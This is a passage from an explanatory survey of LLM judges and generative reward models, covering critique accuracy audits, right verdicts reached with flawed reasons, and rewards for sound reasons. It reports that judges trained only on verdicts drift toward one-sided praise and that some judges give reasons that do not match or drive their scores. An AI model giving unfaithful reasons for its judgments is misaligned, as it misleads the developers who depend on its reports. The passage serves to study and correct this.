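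If Li and colleagues are right that Auto-J's clear structure drew GPT-4's attention away from the content, then GPT-4's ratings partly measure structure, and the human ratings should count for more.

CritiqueLLM reports a smaller test on 100 comparisons drawn from three datasets. GPT-4 decided which of two critiques was better, considering correctness first, then helpfulness, then informativeness, and people checked its decisions and changed some. CritiqueLLM's critiques were judged better than ChatGPT's and about as good as GPT-4's. They were also judged better than those of a version trained on evaluations that GPT-4 wrote when asked directly, which suggests that the Eval-Instruct method made the critiques more informative. But GPT-4 was judging its own work when it compared its critiques with CritiqueLLM's, and the people checking its decisions may have been reluctant to overturn them.

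### Checking the claims one by one

A rater can prefer a critique without checking everything in it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, measured accuracy claim by claim. (Four of them had also worked on Auto-J.) In their method, MetaCritique, GPT-4 first writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review. It then splits the reference critique and the critique being tested into the smallest claims that make sense on their own. Finally, it checks the claims one at a time and calculates two scores:

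precision = true claims in the critique / all claims in the critique

recall = reference claims that the critique covers / all reference claims

The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a critique can't score well with only one safe remark or with complaints about everything.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.2 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8 | 64.3 | 68.7 |
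| Auto-J | 76.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| UltraCM | 73.6 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| SelFee | 69.6 | 51.1 | 54.2 |

On average, nearly a quarter of the claims in an Auto-J critique were false. Sun and colleagues conclude that open critique models need to become more factual. Auto-J leads on F1 only because of its recall, where it has an advantage because the reference critiques come from GPT-4, whose critiques it learned to imitate. People score low on recall partly because they write less, making about three claims per critique while models make eight.

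GPT-4, the checker, also makes mistakes. Its true-or-false labels on critiques by language models matched those of human annotators 88% of the time, about as often as another person's did. The precision scores are therefore approximate, but the ranking of Auto-J below GPT-3.5 is plausible.

*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was a harsher audit. GPT-4-turbo drafted reference critiques for nine kinds of task, and human experts revised them. GPT-4 then graded other critiques from 1 to 10, with the reference set at 8. Auto-J averaged 4.2, compared with 3.7 for its base model, Llama-2-13B, 5.2 for GPT-3.5 and 7.8 for GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo's score is probably too generous because it drafted the references. Training on GPT-4's judgments improved Auto-J's critiques by only half a point.

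The two audits disagree on whether Auto-J or GPT-3.5 is the better critic overall. One likely reason is that they test critics on different tasks. Four of the nine tasks in *CriticEval* are mathematics and coding, where critiques averaged 3.2 across all the models tested, against 4.9 for the other five. MetaCritique's test set leaves out tasks such as code generation, where finding errors takes special tools.

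Lan and colleagues found that the most common failure was missing an error altogether. The critics also did worse on better answers, whose remaining faults are often subtle. Their critiques scored an average of 5.1 on poor answers and 4.7 on good ones. As a policy improves, its reward model would face the same difficulty.

Bad critiques also lead to worse revisions. When models revised their solutions to mathematics and coding problems using critiques that people had checked, 43.7% of the revisions were correct. When they used their own critiques, only 13.0% were correct, slightly lower than the 14.4% they achieved with no critique.

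### Salmon, flight dates and prices

Critiques printed in the papers show these errors more concretely. In one example from Auto-J, a user asked for the best way to grill salmon. The answer recommended medium-high heat, with 5–7 minutes on the skin side, until the fish flakes easily with a fork, and 3–4 minutes more after turning it over. The main criticism in Auto-J's critique is that the answer lacks "specific temperatures or cooking times", but the next sentence quotes both cooking times and calls them vague.

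The complaint about temperature is fair, since "medium-high" isn't a number. But Auto-J's critique also faults the answer for not explaining in detail how to tell when the fish is done, and overlooks the fork test the answer describes. Its other complaints, that the answer lacks credible sources and a personal touch, would fit almost any recipe. Auto-J gives the answer a 5. Li and colleagues present this critique as a success because it takes into account that the user may be a novice cook. A developer reading it to find out why the answer scored 5 would be misled about what the answer contains.

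In another example, Auto-J picks the right answer but gives a partly false reason. The user wants an e-mail telling the family about flights booked for Thanksgiving. Auto-J chooses the e-mail that people preferred, and one reason it gives is that this e-mail includes the arrival and departure dates. The other e-mail includes the same dates, though without the days of the week. Auto-J also praises the winner for asking about plans for meals and activities, and counts this as a separate merit under purpose, body, personalization and information richness.

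In one published example, DeepSeek-GRM praises an answer for its accurate prices, though it has no search tool to check them. People also preferred that answer. In training, a critique that leads to the human verdict gets the same +1 reward whether or not it rests on facts the model could check.

The DeepSeek-GRM team reviewed the model's errors by hand and reported cases in which it failed to follow its own principles when these called for calculation or pattern matching. They expect a code interpreter and a search engine to make its critiques more accurate on tasks that need strict procedures or extensive knowledge. This kind of failure is especially awkward for a reader because the principles look sensible and the mistake comes later, when the model applies them.

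### Right verdicts with flawed reasons

Why doesn't training on correct verdicts get rid of bad reasons? With only two answers to choose between, a judge can easily be right by luck. Suppose it finds the decisive fault in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 40. It will guess right about 20 times, so a quarter of its 80 correct verdicts will have no sound reason behind them, and training will reinforce those critiques along with the rest. A mathematics problem with an open-ended answer is different, since a wrong method rarely leads to the right number. (The shortcuts in DeepSeek-GRM's hinted sampling were an extreme case, because there the model had the verdict before it wrote anything.)

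*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measures how often judges reach the correct verdict with a flawed critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the judges' critiques with ones that people had written for the same pairs. Among correct verdicts, the share with flawed critiques was 26.1% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. The share was very low for solutions to mathematics problems. In one of the paper's examples, the judge picks the better of two answers about the French Revolution because its structure is clearer, and calls both factually correct. The human critic had picked the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

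"Flawed" here means the critique didn't match the human one closely enough. Two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons, so some of the critiques counted as flawed may be sound.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, used a finer measure called rationale consistency. GPT-5 split people's written reasons for a preference into separate points, and the researchers kept examples with three to seven points. Each judge listed its five main reasons. Another model then paired these with the human points, matching each reason to at most one point, and scored each pair from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is each example's total score divided by its number of human points, averaged over all examples.

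The study's example is a request for advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. People preferred the second of two sets of advertisements. They noted that the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, and that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second set. The reasons o3 gave matched three of these four points, for a score of 0.75. Those from o3-mini matched none, and o3-mini praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking how long the advertisements were.

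Even the best of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored only about 0.4. A judge can lose points without giving a wrong reason, since it may notice something that the human raters didn't mention, and five reasons can't cover a list of seven points. Comparing models is more informative. The two OpenAI models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower, a difference that an ordinary benchmark wouldn't show.

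The most worrying result concerns training. Wang and colleagues trained judges with GRPO, rewarding some only for the right verdict and others for the right verdict with matching reasons:

| | Match with human reasons, general test | Match with human reasons, creative writing | One-sided praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.24 | 17.8% |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 0.21 | 0.17 | 62.0% |
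| Rewarded for verdict and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.05% |

After a judge was trained on verdicts alone, well over half of its reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other, and it cited less evidence from the answers. Its verdicts improved during training about as much as those of a judge that was also rewarded for its reasons, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

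DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning also rewards only the verdict, so its critiques may have become less informative as its scores improved, though this is inferred from a different model. Its strong KL penalty keeps it close to a model that had learned from filtered critiques, which may have limited this loss. Auto-J and CritiqueLLM were not trained this way, and the faults in their critiques come from learning by imitation instead.

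### Would a different critique change the score?

Even if a judge's reasons match people's perfectly, it might not have used them to choose its score. An experimenter can test this directly by editing the critique and having the model generate new scores. For example, if DeepSeek-GRM writes that three minutes leaves the yolk runny, the experimenter can change this to "three minutes sets the yolk". If the score for that answer stays at 2, the sentence had little effect on it. The Auto-J, CritiqueLLM and DeepSeek-GRM papers don't include a test like this.

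Indirect evidence suggests that the critique has some influence on the score. CritiqueLLM became less accurate without explanations in its training data, and GPT-4o made slightly better judgments when it used principles that DeepSeek-GRM had written. But when Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons, which shows that a judge can learn to write good reasons without following them.

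A positive result from an editing test would also be inconclusive, because a critique can affect the score without including the real reason for it. Suppose a judge favours long answers. It describes a long answer as "thorough" in its critique, then gives it an 8 because of that word. Changing the word would change the score, but length would still be the underlying cause. To find such a bias, the experimenter also has to edit the answer, for example by padding it with repetition, and see whether the score rises while the critique never mentions length.

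### Rewarding sound reasons

Several recent projects try to train judges to give better reasons. Wang and colleagues multiplied two rewards:

R = R_reasons × R_verdict

The verdict reward is 1 or 0, so a judge that gives good reasons but the wrong verdict gets nothing. The reward for reasons is higher when more of them match the human points and when the matching ones come first. A 30-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 87.1 on RM-Bench and 82.0 on JudgeBench, compared with 84.9 and 75.7 for one rewarded only for verdicts. Used as a reward model, the first judge also produced a better policy, which scored 69.1 instead of 62.0 on Arena-Hard v2's creative writing prompts. On the hard prompts, the gain was only two points, within the margin of error.

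People have to write their reasons down for this to work, and most preference data has only labels. *EnGRICH*, from October 2026, makes a limited supply go further. Its training set has 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with labels alone. The model that lists the decisive points for a pair learns to do so from the human critiques, and then writes lists for the other pairs too. If a critique matches m of the points, misses u and misstates e, its score is

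Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three points matched, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. If the critique had left out the incorrect point, the score would be 6/8, or 0.75, so a false point lowers the score more than an omission does. As in the Qwen team's method, only critiques with the right verdict get this reward, which here is added to the reward for the verdict.

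When every verdict in a group is wrong, the method can still get a right one by showing the judge which points a critique missed or misstated and having it rewrite the critique. The judge doesn't see which answer people preferred, and a revision replaces the original only if it reaches the right verdict.

The *EnGRICH* team compared this with three other rewards. The right-hand columns show how policies did after training with the Gemma judges:

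| Judge's reward | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B judge | Accuracy, Gemma3-12B judge | Policy: exact instructions | Policy: creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 | 83.7 | 19.2 |
| Verdict × matched reasons | 65.9 | 66.6 | 83.6 | 18.9 |
| Verdict and similarity to human critique | 66.3 | 67.2 | 84.1 | 19.7 |
| Verdict and key points | 69.2 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 21.4 |

Before training, the policy scored 84.8 on following exact instructions and 15.2 on creative writing. Training with three of the four judges made it slightly worse at following instructions, and only the judge trained on key points made it better.

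The critiques improved as well. An unreliable critique accompanied 17.1% of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts, compared with 25.8% when the team removed the key-point reward but kept the guided revisions. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones.

The Qwen team's method, in the second row of the table, shows no gain over rewarding verdicts alone. The tie is respectable, because the method could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while the verdict-only judge trained on all 60,000. Still, the benefit of rewarding reasons seems to depend on the data and the details of the method.

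Keypoint-F1 also misses some errors, because it counts a mistake only when the critique misstates one of the listed points. A critique that gets all five points right and then invents three more faults still scores 1. Auto-J's complaint about missing cooking times would not lower the score unless the list included the cooking times.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a mathematical proof model whose reward method DeepSeek used in an experimental version of V3.2. According to Wang and colleagues, it has a "meta-verifier" that penalizes the verifier for reporting defects that aren't in the proof. DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model has a similar name, but it learned to predict whether a critique's verdict is right, not whether its claims are true.

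A meta-verifier might not work outside mathematics, because it is hard to check a critique without a human one to compare it with. In a small test of 49 critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73% of the time when asked directly, and 92% when it compared the main arguments with a human critic's. For GPT-5 mini, a cheaper model of the kind a long training run might use, the figures were 49% and 86%.
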